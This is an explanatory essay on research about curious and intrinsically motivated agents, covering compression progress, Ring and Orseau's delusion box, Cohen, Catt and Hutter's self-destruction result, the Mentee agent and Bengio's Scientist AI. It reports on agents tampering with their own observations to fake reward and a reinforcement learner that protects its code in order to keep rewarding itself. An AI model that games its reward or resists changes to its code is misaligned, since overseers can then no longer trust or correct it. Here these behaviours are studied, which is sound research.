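The formula in *Driven by Compression Progress* counts bits, and each new key saves as many bits as the last, even after the agent has learned the whole scheme from the first few keys. One might object that the device is no longer novel by then, since the paper refers to regularities that were previously unknown. In terms of the card example, though, the agent soon knows only the encryption method, which is a law, while the device can forever replace the key, which is a hidden state.

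Scoring both programs on future observations instead of past ones would remove this reward, since an old key doesn't help with the next encrypted string. But the agent would then have a reason to choose future observations that make the new program score better, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

Looks proposed weighting the data so that compressing books or images of faces would count but compressing pseudo-random sequences would not. This would probably work on the device, but only because a person has decided in advance what is worth understanding, and relying on that decision means accepting much of Yudkowsky's point. A recent approach called OMNI makes the decision with a language model, which has learned human ideas of what is interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that this will work in fields people have not explored, or for systems that learn very differently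 from people.

They propose that an agent should instead estimate how much compression progress is still to come. Using the theory of shortest programs, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the computing effort spent since the last one. Experiments with three very simple kinds of computer agreed with this prediction. An agent following such a rule would eventually give up on somebody else's encrypted string. The rule would not help if the agent had built the device itself, because the agent would then know that the key was coming.

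In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's paper, one commenter argued that agents that get bored only when boredom serves their goals need not create a worthless future, because a task as large as expanding through the galaxy would keep them experimenting for a very long time. That may be true of agents with other goals, but an agent that wants compression progress could get it from the device without expanding.

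### The delusion box

An agent that can build a device to feed it data might also be able to tamper with its own senses. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) models this with an imaginary "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but at every step the agent can give it a program that rewrites the next observation.

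Ring and Orseau asked what four kinds of agent would do with it:

- **A reinforcement learner** receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. If it could otherwise expect an average reward of $\bar r$, it starts no later than when its belief in the box exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, or about 67% for an average reward of 0.5.
- **A goal-seeker** judges success by what it observes, so it programs the box to show that it has reached its goal.
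- **A prediction-seeker** receives a reward for each correct prediction. It programs the box to show something predictable, which blinds it to the rest of the world.
- **A knowledge-seeker** receives a reward for ruling out possible worlds. It has no reason to keep using the box.

For example, suppose the knowledge-seeker has narrowed the possible worlds down to 1,024, all of which contain a delusion box. If it uses the box to write its own observations, it will see the same thing in all 1,024 worlds, so it can't rule any out. If it leaves the box alone, ten well-chosen yes-or-no observations could identify the right one.

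The argument makes the strong assumptions that every possible world is a deterministic computer program and that the agent has unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers an idealized version that already knows which program runs its world, and they expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way.

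Under these assumptions, the agent can't create information, because the program that runs the world determines the order of the cards after every future shuffle. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely programs can learn at most 10 bits in total, whatever it does with the cards. If the world contains real randomness, this knowledge-seeking agent is attracted to noise, as described earlier.

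The argument would also be weaker for an agent with limited computing power. Such an agent could load the box with a pseudo-random number generator whose output it couldn't predict, and keep earning reward from it. The knowledge-seeker resists the delusion box, and Looks's ideal compressor gains almost nothing from the seed, because each could already work out anything it can generate.

In the second half of the paper, the world can also rewrite the agent's code. The reinforcement learner then behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward as long as it keeps running. The knowledge-seeker protects its code too, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal, so it still has to learn. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports the narrower claim that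 such an agent would have less reason to deceive itself. It could still do a lot of damage while learning.

### Trying everything

*Driven by Compression Progress* sets aside the possibility that curiosity may be harmful and "kill the cat". In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a certain kind of thorough exploration does cause such harm. Their theorem covers "asymptotically optimal" agents that seek an extrinsic reward. In any world that a computer program could describe, such an agent's expected future reward must approach the best it could get from its current position. Because optimality is judged from the current position, an agent in an inescapable trap still counts as optimal if it makes the best of the trap.

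The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real world leads to nearly maximal rewards forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under its assumptions, every conceivable event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. One such event is the agent's destruction. If this becomes inaccessible, meaning that no later action offers a recognizable chance of bringing it about, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They argue that a real-world agent would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself, and mention that even a pen gives a person that power.

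The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some risky sequence of actions a hundred times and will never try it again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which the next attempt would bring maximal rewards forever.
3. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that world too, so it must try again. By the same reasoning, it tries every such sequence infinitely often.
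4. If each attempt has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, it will eventually be destroyed.

With a 1% risk per attempt, for example, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.004%.

The result covers all three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, and it doesn't need the No Heaven assumption for them. One of these agents, Inq, comes from the same researchers' *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) and explores more often when it expects to learn more. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn about the laws of its world, and the probability that it explores falls toward zero. The result still applies to Inq because it tries everything infinitely often, at longer and longer intervals.

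The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it could be long after any real agent had stopped running. The disaster follows from the guarantee that the agent will do well in all computable worlds, including those where jumping off a cliff is greatly rewarded only on the hundred-and-first attempt, so the theorem doesn't apply to curious agents without that guarantee. A knowledge-seeking agent can avoid traps it believes exist, but it may still fall into one it doesn't know about.

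Agents that give up this guarantee can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent believes there is an even chance that the second action will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59 on average, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the first action is better. The agent may miss a large reward this way, but most sensible people accept the same kind of risk when they avoid dangerous experiments.

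Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The greater the expected information gain from watching the mentor act, the more likely Mentee is to hand over control. Otherwise it pursues the extrinsic reward according to its current beliefs. Information gain is not part of that objective, so Mentee has no incentive to shuffle cards. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less, provided that its prior includes the mentor's true policy and its planning horizon is bounded.

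In experiments, Mentee ran on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor or the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor makes only exploration safe, so Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on a mistaken belief.

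### Separating the objective from the world

A more radical option is to prevent the system from influencing the data that determine its score. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would help with research without pursuing goals in the world. To keep it from pursuing such goals, they suggest using a training objective that does not depend on its interactions with the real world, or restricting questions to counterfactual situations. With such an objective, the system could not improve its score by shuffling a deck, building an encryption device or changing what people read.

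Users could reintroduce the incentive by asking the system to rank experiments by how much information each would provide. An experiment that decides between two theories yields at most 1 bit about which is true, whereas shuffling a deck and turning it over yields 226 bits about the cards. To get a sensible ranking, users would have to ask how much information each experiment would provide about the theories, in which case shuffling the deck would score zero.
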